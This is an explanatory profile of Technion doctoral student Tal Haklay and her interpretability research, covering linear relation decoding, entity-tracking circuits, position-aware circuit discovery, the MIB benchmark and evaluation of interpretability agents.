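# Tal Haklay: career, research on circuits in language models, and views on interpretability

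## Who is Tal Haklay, and what did her first papers find?

Tal Haklay is a doctoral student in computer science at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. She works on interpretability, which is research that explains how a trained neural network produces its outputs. She studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and in most of her papers she investigates which parts of a model carry out a particular task. Her adviser is Yonatan Belinkov, an associate professor who wants to understand how such systems reach their decisions in order to control them and make them more robust, according to the Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov*. Haklay writes on her home page that she is mainly interested in methods that allow analysis at scale and apply to real-world settings.

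All of Haklay's degrees are from the Technion. According to her CV of July 2025, she studied for her bachelor's from October 2018 to March 2022, went straight on to a master's, and began her doctorate in February 2025. From June 2020 to February 2022 she also worked at Intel as a student software engineer, implementing image-processing algorithms in C++. During her master's she spent two years as a teaching assistant on introductory courses in artificial intelligence and natural language processing. In 2024 she won the Final Prize for outstanding master's students. The Technion's *Registration Has Opened For The "2024 Final Award"* (2024) advertised 15 of these awards, worth 10,000 shekels each. In October 2025 she received a scholarship for outstanding doctoral students in high-tech subjects from VATAT, the planning and budgeting committee of Israel's Council for Higher Education. The Technion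 announced it in *Warm Congratulations to Tal Haklay and Marwa Mouallem* (2025).

Much of her work outside research concerns women in computer science. She co-founded She S, which the Technion describes as a community of female students in the faculty that meets several times a semester. She also manages the researchers' community of Baot, a network for women in Israel. As an undergraduate she set up a mentoring scheme, and more than 200 new students and 170 mentors soon signed up, according to the Technion's *Social Excellence Award for Establishing Unique Mentoring Project* (2021). The faculty gave her its 2020 award for social involvement. She also co-organised the first workshop on "actionable" interpretability, at a machine learning conference in July 2025.

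Haklay was third author on her first two papers, which appeared in 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, while she was a master's student. Both grew out of a collaboration with David Bau's group at Northeastern University in Boston, and Bau is a co-author of all four papers on her July 2025 CV. Two other early co-authors, Nikhil Prakash and Tamar Rott Shaham, worked with her again on a 2026 paper about AI agents that do interpretability research. The first paper she led, on a search method that accounts for position in the input, came out as a preprint on 7 February 2025, the month her master's ended.

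### Basic concepts

The vocabulary of these papers is easiest to learn from one sentence: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A reader will complete it with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigates how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, does the same. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

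A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or word pieces, and each token's place in the input is its token position. At every position, the model computes a long list of numbers, called a representation or hidden state, which each successive layer of the network updates. The model predicts the next word from the representation at the last position, here the word "to". "Mary" appears many positions earlier, so information about it has to reach the last position through attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier token positions to the current one. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

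A circuit is a small part of the model's network of components and connections that carries out one task. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads for the Mary-and-John task. In the circuit's main pathway, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Other heads, active at "to", use that signal to steer a last set of heads, the "name movers", away from John. The name movers therefore attend to Mary and copy her name into the prediction. An edge is a connection that feeds one component's output into another, such as the one from the steering heads to the name movers.

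To find out which components matter, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on a different input, in this case a sentence with three unrelated names, and record one head's activity. Then they run the original sentence, substituting the recorded activity for the head's own. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops sharply, the output depended on that head. Wang and colleagues used a finer version called path patching, which replaces activity only along chosen connections, and worked backwards from the output.

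Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test its faithfulness by disabling everything outside it and measuring how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues disabled attention heads by fixing them at their average activity, and the circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin between the two names. But a high score does not prove that a circuit is complete. When they disabled all the name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads compensated.

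### A linear formula for facts

Haklay's first paper, *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2023), was about a different kind of task, the recall of facts. It treated a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). Haklay was the third of eight authors, and ICLR selected the paper as a "spotlight". Earlier research had shown that a model's first layers add facts about a subject to the representation of its name. By the middle of the network, the representation at the end of "Miles Davis" already encodes that he played the trumpet, along with his birthplace and many other facts. Nobody had described how the model computes the word "trumpet" from that representation when the prompt asks for an instrument.

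That computation passes through many layers and is highly non-linear. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether, for a given relation, a very simple function could stand in for all of it. Call *s* the subject's representation at an intermediate layer, *o* the final-layer representation from which the model reads off its answer, and *F* the model's own computation from *s* to *o*. The proposed substitute is an affine function, meaning multiplication by a matrix *W* followed by the addition of a fixed offset *b*:

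*F*(*s*) ≈ *Ws* + *b*

One matrix and one offset have to serve every subject of the relation, whether Miles Davis or a tuba player.

Estimating *W* and *b* requires no training. For an example subject *s*₀, Hernandez and colleagues set *W* to the Jacobian of *F* at *s*₀, a matrix that records how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. Close to *s*₀, *F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *W*(*s* − *s*₀), so *b* = *F*(*s*₀) − *Ws*₀. They averaged *W* and *b* over eight examples of each relation. They found the resulting slope too shallow, so they multiplied *W* by a constant, β. For GPT-J, their main model, they used β = 2.25, which raised the formula's average agreement with the model from 43% to 59%.

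They then put the formula through two tests. The first they called faithfulness, here applied to a formula instead of a circuit: on new subjects, how often is the formula's top word the same as the full model's? The second test concerned cause and effect, since a representation can contain information that the model never uses. If the formula describes the real computation, then running it backwards should show how to change the answer. Suppose the aim is to make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The researchers take the output representation *o*′ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and compute the change

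Δ*s* = *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*)

They add it to the representation of "Miles Davis" and let the rest of the model run. The edit succeeds if "guitar" comes out on top. (In practice they used an approximate inverse that drops the weakest directions of *W*, which mostly add noise.)

The dataset covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, including capital cities, antonyms and stereotypes about the gender of doctors. The evaluation used only the facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the formula recovered the answer for a majority of subjects. Capital cities were among the relations where it worked best. There, the formula agreed with GPT-J in 84% to 87% of cases, depending on the wording of the prompt, and edits worked in 92% to 94%. Averaged over all relations, edits succeeded 81% of the time, so the formula could often change an answer even where it could not reliably predict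 one.

Linear methods failed on other relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried matched the model on more than 6% of them. The worst results came from relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that these sets of answers may be too large for the model to encode linearly at any single layer, and that it may instead use a more complicated procedure spread over several layers.

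The researchers also used the formula as a tool they called the attribute lens. They told GPT-J twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then asked it to complete the sentence a third time. On 11,891 prompts of this type, the model put the true answer first only 2% of the time. But the correct fact was often still present inside the model when it was about to output a false one. Applying the relation's formula to the model's internal representation of the subject put the true answer first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%.

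GPT-J dates from 2021, but the unevenness persists in newer models. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the measurement on OLMo-3-7B. The formula agreed with the model on 87.5% of capital cities and 7.5% of people's fathers. The researchers also offered a new explanation for this difference, based on how readily a subject's representation brings up the model's eventual answer. They measured this with the neutral prompt "[name] is known for", which gives no information about the relation. The resulting score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the linear formula's success across 28 relations. Linearity may therefore depend largely on what a subject's representation makes prominent, and less on the relation itself. The evidence is correlational, and the score predicts least accurately at the extremes. The formula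 does much worse than the score predicts for fathers, mothers and chief executives. These relations all have hundreds of possible answers, which fits the explanation Hernandez and colleagues had suggested.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that the formula also works better when subject and object often occur together in the model's training data. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, found that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing. The effect of phrasing is a little surprising, because rewording the prompt had made almost no difference in the four relations for which Hernandez and colleagues reported this comparison.

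In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) examined what the matrices encode by applying each relation's matrix to the subjects of every other relation. Many matrices also worked for other relations, which they should not have done if each captured a distinct relation. For instance, the matrices for "country of a capital city" and "country of a food" both seem to extract a general property, the country associated with something. This overlap also explains why Christ and colleagues could compress all 47 matrices, about 788 million numbers, into a shared structure with fewer than a million and still decode the answers better than with the original procedure. The formulas are therefore probably less precise than the term "relation decoding" suggests.

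The 48% figure may underestimate how much is linearly encoded, because eight examples are few. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained linear maps on much more data per relation to predict the vector that represents the answer word at the model's output. In three newer models, the right answer came first in 53% to 55% of cases at the best layer, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. But the original scoring was lenient, because Hernandez and colleagues checked only the first token of each answer, a limitation they acknowledged. Rohweder and colleagues show how much this can matter. When asked where people studied, OLMo-3-7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a formula that outputs the same word gets full credit without identifying any university.

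### Tracking objects in boxes

Haklay's second paper, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), returned to circuits and examined what happens to them when a model is trained further. She was the third of five authors. Developers routinely fine-tune a general model on narrower data, such as conversations or arithmetic, and this sometimes improves abilities that seem unrelated to the new data. Haklay and her colleagues studied one such ability to find out why.

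The ability is entity tracking, which means keeping track of facts about the things in a text. The model reads a list of seven objects, each in a box labeled with a random letter, that starts with something like "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q". It then has to complete "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would succeed 14% of the time. The list names each object before its box, but the question names the box first, so the model cannot find matching text and copy what comes next.

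Prakash and colleagues began with LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023. They used path patching as Wang and colleagues had, starting from the heads that directly affect the output and working backwards, and then pruned the heads that contributed almost nothing. The remaining circuit has 72 attention heads in four groups, each active at a particular token position. The first group is active at the earlier mention of the queried box and collects information about that part of the list. The second, at the box label in the question, detects where the correct object is in the list. The third passes this location to the end of the input, and the fourth, the "value fetchers", uses it to find the object and retrieve its name.

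The circuit mostly passes along a position rather than the name of the object or the letter on the box. The researchers showed this with matched pairs of inputs. In one text, Boxes X, Y and Z hold a document, a pot and a cross, and the question asks about Box X. In the other, Boxes A, B and C hold a book, a cup and a computer, and the question asks about Box C, the third box. The researchers copied the activity of certain heads from the model's run on the second text into its run on the first. Heads that carry the object itself should make the model answer "computer", while heads that carry its position should make it answer "cross", the third object in the first text's list. About 70% of the heads in each of the two middle groups carried position, while all the value fetchers carried the object. The first group failed every such test, and the researchers labelled it "structure readers" based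 only on where its heads attend. Haklay and other co-authors later revisited this circuit's labels in a study of how to judge AI-written explanations.

Prakash and colleagues then took the 72 heads they had found in LLaMA-7B and tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Model | Data for fine-tuning | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72-head circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
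| LLaMA-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic (small add-on weights) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (all weights) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. In both arithmetic models, the original circuit alone does better than the whole of LLaMA-7B, so fine-tuning evidently improved the circuit rather than replacing it. Fine-tuning also enlarged the circuit. When the researchers searched Goat-7B and FLoat-7B from scratch, they found 175-head circuits that roughly contain the original one. The additional heads do the same jobs as the original ones.

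To find where the improvement came from, the researchers introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary patching copies activity from a model's run on one input into the same model's run on another. The researchers instead gave the same input to two models and copied the activity of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into LLaMA-7B. Copying the value fetchers alone raised LLaMA-7B to the accuracy of the arithmetic models, and copying the heads that transmit position also helped considerably. The method could have failed, because fine-tuning might have changed how the heads encode the information they pass to each other.

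The title's claim that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms rests on one task and one family of small models, and Prakash and colleagues say that only more tasks and models can show whether it is typical. In their ethics statement, they suggest that if developers build safe base models, fine-tuning is much less likely to introduce new dangerous behaviour. That is a large extrapolation from a task about objects in boxes, since a fine-tuned model that tracks objects with its old circuit might still acquire new mechanisms elsewhere.

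*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports later tests of how models retrieve the right object, covering nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and ten tasks in which a model must link one item to another. Retrieval by position works well for items near the beginning or end of the input but becomes unreliable in the middle. Models compensate with a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word linked to it, and a "reflexive" mechanism, which points directly to the item. On this evidence, the positional account that Prakash and colleagues gave is right about an important part of the process but incomplete.

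The contents of the boxes in their experiment also never change. Nobody moves the apple from Box F to Box Q, although in ordinary language tracking usually means following such moves. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) points out that mechanistic studies of realistic models had covered only these static situations, and examines how a model updates its record when something moves.

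## Why does token position matter when looking for circuits in a language model?

Prakash and colleagues found the circuit for tracking objects in boxes through a largely manual search, and each of its four groups of heads works at a particular token position. Manual searches are slow and leave room for human bias. Automatic methods score every edge in the model, but they usually ignore position, so they include each edge in the circuit at every token of the input. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measured the errors this causes and proposed a method that takes position into account. Haklay was first author, with Hadas Orgad, David Bau, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, and the paper appeared in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna.

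### How automatic methods score an edge

The paper builds on edge attribution patching (EAP), which Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy introduced in 2023 as a fast approximation of activation patching. Exact patching requires a separate run of the model for each edge, and even GPT-2 small has roughly 10,000 edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). EAP estimates the effects of patching all the edges from a few runs.

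Take an edge from a sender *u* to a receiver *v*. Call *z*ᵤ the sender's output on the original input and *z*ᵤ* its output on a counterfactual input, such as the sentence with three unrelated names. *M* is a measure of the model's behaviour, such as its margin between "Mary" and "John". The gradient ∇ᵥ*M* records how much *M* changes when each number in the receiver's input changes slightly. The estimated effect of patching the edge is

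(*z*ᵤ* − *z*ᵤ) · ∇ᵥ*M*

EAP multiplies the change in the sender's output by how sensitive the result is to changes at the receiver. A large positive or negative score means that the edge matters.

An edge gets a separate score at each token position, and earlier methods add these scores before ranking the edges. Suppose an edge scores +10 at one position and −9 at another. The sum is 1, so the edge ranks near the bottom and is left out of the circuit, although it matters a great deal at both positions. Haklay and her co-authors call this cancellation. Adding the scores can also cause overestimation, where a weak edge displaces a strong one. For example, an edge that scores 0.5 at each of eight positions has a sum of 4, so it outranks an edge that scores 3 at a single position.

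To measure cancellation, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task twice, first by adding each edge's signed scores across positions, then by dropping the signs before adding so that nothing could cancel. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. To measure overestimation, they compared the sum of the unsigned scores with a ranking based on each edge's largest score at any one position, and 17.5% of the top 1% differed. Rankings also vary with the choice of examples, so as a control the researchers applied the same ranking rule to three subsets of the data. Those rankings differed by only 3.9% and 3.6%.

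These effects are clear but moderate, since the rankings still share more than four-fifths of their top edges. The comparison also does not show which ranking is more accurate. But later evidence indicates that importance is very unevenly distributed over positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) computed separate scores for each position in five models, on prompts containing a repeated sequence. Between 64% and 74% of the total score fell on the position where the model makes its prediction.

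### Position-aware edge attribution patching

The EAP formula covers only edges within one position, so keeping its scores separate for each position would still miss the connections between positions. A component adds its output to the representation at its own position, and only later components at that position read it directly. Information moves between positions only inside attention heads. Haklay's method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), therefore also has to score the connections between positions inside those heads.

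At every position, an attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To produce its output at position *t*, the head compares the query from *t* with the keys from *t* and all earlier positions. Closer matches get larger weights, and the weights sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, which carry the content, and multiplies that sum by a matrix to get the output.

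PEAP represents the link from an earlier position *t*′ to position *t* as three edges, one for each kind of vector. To score an edge, it replaces a single vector with its counterfactual version and recalculates the head's output at *t*:

- Replacing the value at *t*′ changes the content that the head retrieves from there, while the weights stay the same.
- Replacing the key at *t*′ changes how much weight that position gets, and so also the weights of the others.
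- Replacing the query changes the weights too. PEAP makes this replacement only where the query meets the key from *t*′, so that the score belongs to that one pair of positions.

If *z*ₕ is the head's original output and *z*ₕ* the recalculated one, the score is

(*z*ₕ* − *z*ₕ) · ∇*M*

where the gradient is now taken at the head's output. The calculation inside the head is exact, and only the effect on the rest of the model is an approximation. In the Mary-and-John sentence, for example, patching the value at "Mary" for a name-mover head at "to" estimates how much the answer depends on the content copied from that position.

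Once every edge has a score, a greedy algorithm builds the circuit. It starts from the model's output at the last position and repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that feed into a component already in the circuit. When the circuit reaches the chosen size, the algorithm deletes any component without a path back to the input. The result is a list of edges and positions, and researchers still have to work out what each component does.

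### Schemas for inputs of different lengths

A circuit should describe a whole task, so the method has to combine scores from many examples. This is easy if every example has the same number of tokens and each position plays the same role. But if one sentence has "war" where another has "Black Plague", the later words fall at different positions.

Haklay and her co-authors solve this with a schema, which divides every input into the same labelled spans in the same order. "War" and "Black Plague" can both fill a span called "Subject". The schema defines an abstract graph of the model in which each span counts as one position. To score an abstract edge between two spans, the method adds up the scores of all the real edges that run between their tokens, then averages over the examples:

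*g*(*e*) = (1/*N*) Σₓ Σₑ′ *g*ₓ(*e*′)

Here *N* is the number of examples, *x* is one example, and *e*′ runs over the real edges in *x* that correspond to the abstract edge *e*. The inner sum keeps the scores' signs, so positive and negative scores can still cancel within a long span. Important tokens therefore need their own spans in the schema. To test the circuit on a sentence, the researchers translate each abstract edge back into all its real edges.

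Writing a schema by hand requires knowing both the task and the model, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, write it instead. Claude drafts three schemas from five examples each and merges them into one. If it cannot apply the merged schema to at least 80% of the 15 examples, it starts again. Claude then divides each example in the dataset into the schema's spans.

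Claude sees only the text, however, so even a sensible division of a sentence may not match how the model under study processes it. The researchers therefore added a saliency mask, which marks the tokens that most affect the model's answer. They multiply each token's input vector by the gradient of *M*, take the size of the result, and convert these sizes into shares that sum to one. In a prompt of *n* tokens, the mask marks every token whose share exceeds 1/*n*. They instruct Claude to give a token its own span if the mask marks it in many examples.

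The main results used the best of three runs for each setting. In those runs, 92% to 100% of Claude's divisions were valid, meaning that the spans were in the right order and covered every token once. A human applying the same schemas agreed with 82% to 100% of the spans. Validity in the other runs fell as low as 48%. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o did not reach the required standard.

### Experiments

The researchers tested PEAP on three tasks, using 500 examples to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. They studied the Mary-and-John task in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, a much larger model from Meta.

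The Greater-Than task uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. In the counterfactual version, the war starts in 1701. The experiment covers only GPT-2 small, because Llama-3-8B splits a year into its first three digits and its last digit, which does not suit the prompt.

Winobias concerns gender stereotypes and includes prompts such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by "The pronoun she refers to the". The right answer is the doctor, and the stereotyped answer is the nurse. On prompts of this type, Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped answer 64.8% of the time and the right one 34.5%. The researchers kept only examples where the model gave the stereotyped answer, to find the components responsible for it.

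Haklay and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's value of *M* divided by the full model's. If the margin for "Mary" is 4 in the full model and 3 in the circuit, soft faithfulness is 75%. Hard faithfulness is the share of examples in which the circuit and the full model predict the same next token. They consider the hard version closer to actual behaviour and used it for their main results.

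On all three tasks, position-aware circuits reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than position-blind ones. On Greater-Than, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. The mask generally improved Claude's schemas, making them about as good as those that humans wrote. On Greater-Than, for example, Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span without the mask, but with it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema does. The mask's benefit is less consistent in the full results. On the Mary-and-John task in Llama-3-8B, all three kinds of schema performed about equally well, and on Winobias the human schema was generally best at matching the model's predictions.

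Small Winobias circuits also behaved unexpectedly, often giving the right answer even though the full model had given the stereotyped one on every example. As the circuits grew, stereotyped answers became more common. The researchers suggest that some components may support both answers at once. They did not examine components individually, so it is too early to conclude that the model first works out the right answer and then overrides it.

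### Is the size comparison fair?

In these experiments, a circuit's size is the number of edges it has in a graph with a separate copy of every component at every position. For the Mary-and-John task, this graph averages about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. The paper implies that an edge in a position-blind circuit counts once for each position, because the circuit has to include it at every position. A Greater-Than prompt has 12 tokens, so one position-blind edge can add as much to a circuit's size as 12 position-aware edges.

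This rule is reasonable for a faithfulness test because it measures how much of the model's computation is still running. It also applies to schema circuits, since the researchers translate the circuit back and then count the real edges. It is less suitable for measuring how much a person has to read, because a position-blind circuit is a shorter list than its edge count suggests. Even so, the rule can account for only about one order of magnitude of the reported gap on Greater-Than, which is larger than that.

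A bigger limitation is that the position-blind circuits used for comparison came from ordinary EAP. This comparison isolates the effect of position but does not show that PEAP beats the best position-blind methods. The researchers also acknowledge two limits of schemas. All examples must have the same spans in the same order, so they had to split the Mary-and-John sentences into two datasets, depending on which name comes first. There is also no gold standard for a schema, so nobody knows in advance which kind will work best.

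Other researchers have started to use the method. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied PEAP to language models that grade text, because a grader has to relate separate parts of its input. Its examples came in pairs that pushed the rating in opposite directions, so it added a correction to stop their scores from cancelling out. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, includes PEAP as a research algorithm but not in its stable tier.

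### MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods

Haklay also co-wrote *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares methods on common tasks and models. *MIB* has 23 authors and credits her with work on the code. The benchmark has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model represents a particular concept.

The circuit track measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, so that a method cannot win just because one size suits it. One of its two scores is the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and a perfect 1, so lower is better. The best method overall was EAP with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between the counterfactual and the original input. On the Mary-and-John task in Qwen-2.5, a small model from Alibaba, it scored 0.02, compared with 0.15 for ordinary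 EAP and 0.72 for random circuits. Exact patching of every edge did surprisingly badly, at 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow. Exact patching also tests edges one at a time, and those results may not predict the effect of disabling many edges together.

In the concept track, a method might have to find where the model stores the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions in a representation from labelled examples, performed best. Sparse autoencoders, a popular way of splitting representations into many features, did no better than the representation's raw dimensions.

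MIB does not test positional circuits. Entries to its circuit track give each component or edge one score or yes-or-no decision, regardless of token position, and PEAP is not among the methods compared. Only the concept track lets entrants choose token positions. A public competition later in 2025 kept this arrangement (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Combining several methods' scores worked well, as did discarding edges with unstable scores, but no method was best on both measures.

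Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that the scores of 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small changed sign between samples of Mary-and-John data. They also replaced the greedy algorithm with one that finds the set of edges with the highest total score. The totals rose significantly, but faithfulness improved only modestly, which suggests that the scores measure importance imperfectly. PEAP uses the same kind of gradient approximation and averages signed scores over examples, so it probably shares this weakness.

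### How much does a faithful circuit prove?

A faithfulness score depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model, a step known as ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders retested the Mary-and-John circuit, which had originally scored 87%, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). They varied whether they disabled components or edges, whether they substituted average activity or activity from another input, and whether they distinguished between token positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. Disabling edges at specific positions, which best matches the original description of the circuit, gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit typically preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

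There may be no single correct circuit to find, because whether an edge seems necessary can depend on how it is tested. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny model, built from a known program, that computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its edges carries only information about token position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activity with that from another input changes nothing, so the edge seems unnecessary, but setting its activity to zero breaks the model, which makes the edge seem essential.

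Haklay and colleagues follow one of that paper's recommendations by testing circuits defined by position with position-specific ablations. Hard faithfulness also cannot exceed 100%, and it measures agreement on each example, so large errors in opposite directions cannot average out. But their results still depend on the ablations they chose, which used counterfactual inputs for two tasks and average activity for Winobias. The advantage of their circuits over position-blind ones is therefore better established than any particular faithfulness score.

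Even a high faithfulness score under a suitable ablation does not show that the model uses a single mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about objects in boxes. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the two tasks rely on different mechanisms. Nearly all the edges of the mixed circuit also appeared in one or both of the separate circuits. The search had merged two mechanisms into one circuit, which the faithfulness scores did not reveal.

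Even within one task, a circuit found on one variant may not work on another. Rai and colleagues tested this by creating variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the Mary-and-John sentences. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In the task about objects in boxes, an object's position in the list mattered a great deal. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

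These circuits did not distinguish between token positions, but PEAP would not automatically avoid the problem. Even if a schema gave each box its own span, averaging over questions about different boxes would still merge their mechanisms. Rai and colleagues propose first grouping examples with similar edge scores, then finding a separate circuit for each group. Their grouping works with any existing search method, so researchers could combine it with PEAP.

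## Can AI agents explain circuits, and how can their explanations be checked?

PEAP finds circuits but does not explain them. Haklay's second first-author paper, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), examines whether a language model can work out what each component of a circuit does, and how to tell if it has succeeded. She and seven co-authors built an interpretability agent, a system based on a language model that designs and runs its own experiments to explain another model. The agent did fairly well when its explanations were compared with those published by human researchers, but most of the paper is about why that test is unreliable. The paper came out as a preprint in March 2026 and later appeared at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models.

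Chenhao Tan wrote in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the bottleneck had moved that year from getting AI agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their results.

### How the agent works

A researcher gives the agent a known circuit and 20 prompts for the task, such as sentences about Mary and John. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, then studies one component at a time. In each round it reads the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and chooses experiments to decide between them. It has four tools:

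- Attention patterns show which earlier tokens a head attends to.
- The logit lens converts a component's output directly into probabilities for the next word.
- Activation patching works as in earlier circuit studies, with the agent choosing the second prompt.
- A token index numbers the tokens in a prompt, so that the agent can aim an experiment at the right position.

The instructions require patching, because attention and logit lens results alone cannot show that a component affects the answer. The agent can also write its own prompts. In one run it studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the "name movers" in the Mary-and-John circuit. In the first results, the head gave 81% to 87% of its attention to the person receiving the gift. To test whether this happened only with verbs of giving, the agent tried sentences in which Sarah "talked to" someone. It also swapped the order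 of the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head picks out the person who is not acting, and does so only for human names.

After the agent has described every component, Claude groups the components by function, separately for each token position. It works from the written descriptions and runs no further experiments.

### The comparison with published explanations

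Replication-based evaluation tests whether an interpretability agent reproduces explanations that human researchers have published. Haklay and colleagues collected six published circuit analyses. Two covered the Mary-and-John task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M, another small model. The others covered the Greater-Than task, the completion of three-letter acronyms, questions about the colours of objects, and the task about objects in boxes. Each circuit had 8 to 64 components, which the original researchers had sorted into two to seven groups.

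OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as judge. It read each of the agent's explanations and matched it to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The researchers then calculated three kinds of accuracy:

- Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose explanation GPT-5 matched to the right published group.
- Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the agent's description of each group. It is the share of the group's members that belong to the published group GPT-5 chose, averaged over groups.
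- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones in the best possible way and counts how many components end up in the right place.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. For comparison, the researchers also built a one-shot system in which Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools and explained each component in a single pass, without being able to run its own experiments. Both systems came reasonably close to the published analyses, but neither matched them consistently. The agent did no better overall than the one-shot system.

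This is a fairly lenient test. GPT-5 had to choose from a short list, so it could still match a vague explanation correctly. On Greater-Than, which has only two groups, random guessing would be right about half the time.

### Why agreement with humans can mislead

The published explanations are not always right. Tigges and colleagues (2024) labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label therefore probably describes a real tendency of the head, but not its full behavior. A replication test would still penalize the agent for disagreeing with the label.

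Another doubtful label came from Haklay's own earlier work. She and her co-authors had called a large group of heads in the circuit for objects in boxes "value fetchers", for retrieving the right object. Both AI systems described some of these heads differently, so the researchers tested all 40 on 500 examples. Of these heads, 28 attended most to the correct object less than half the time. One did so in only 17% of examples, and according to the logit lens its output favoured a wrong object in 66%. Others fitted the label well, including one that attended most to the correct object 90% of the time and never favoured a wrong one. The label may still be a fair summary of what the group does together, since many weak contributions can add up to the right answer, but it is a poor standard for judging explanations of single heads.

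A second problem is that the test scores only the final explanation, not how the system reached it. The agent sensibly used experiments on companies and third parties to check whether its hypothesis generalised. The one-shot system could not make such checks, but it gets the same credit if its explanation matches. Errors can also go unnoticed. The agent added to its account of the name mover that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments could have shown. GPT-5 only had to pick the closest published description, so a remark like this need not lower the agent's score.

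The most serious problem is memorisation. The Mary-and-John circuit is famous among interpretability researchers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about it without providing any experimental results, Claude named the paper that described it and listed the heads by layer and number. The answer printed in Haklay and colleagues' paper puts 16 of the 18 heads used in the evaluation in the right groups, with a couple of mistakes. GPT-5 also recalled parts of the circuit, but less accurately.

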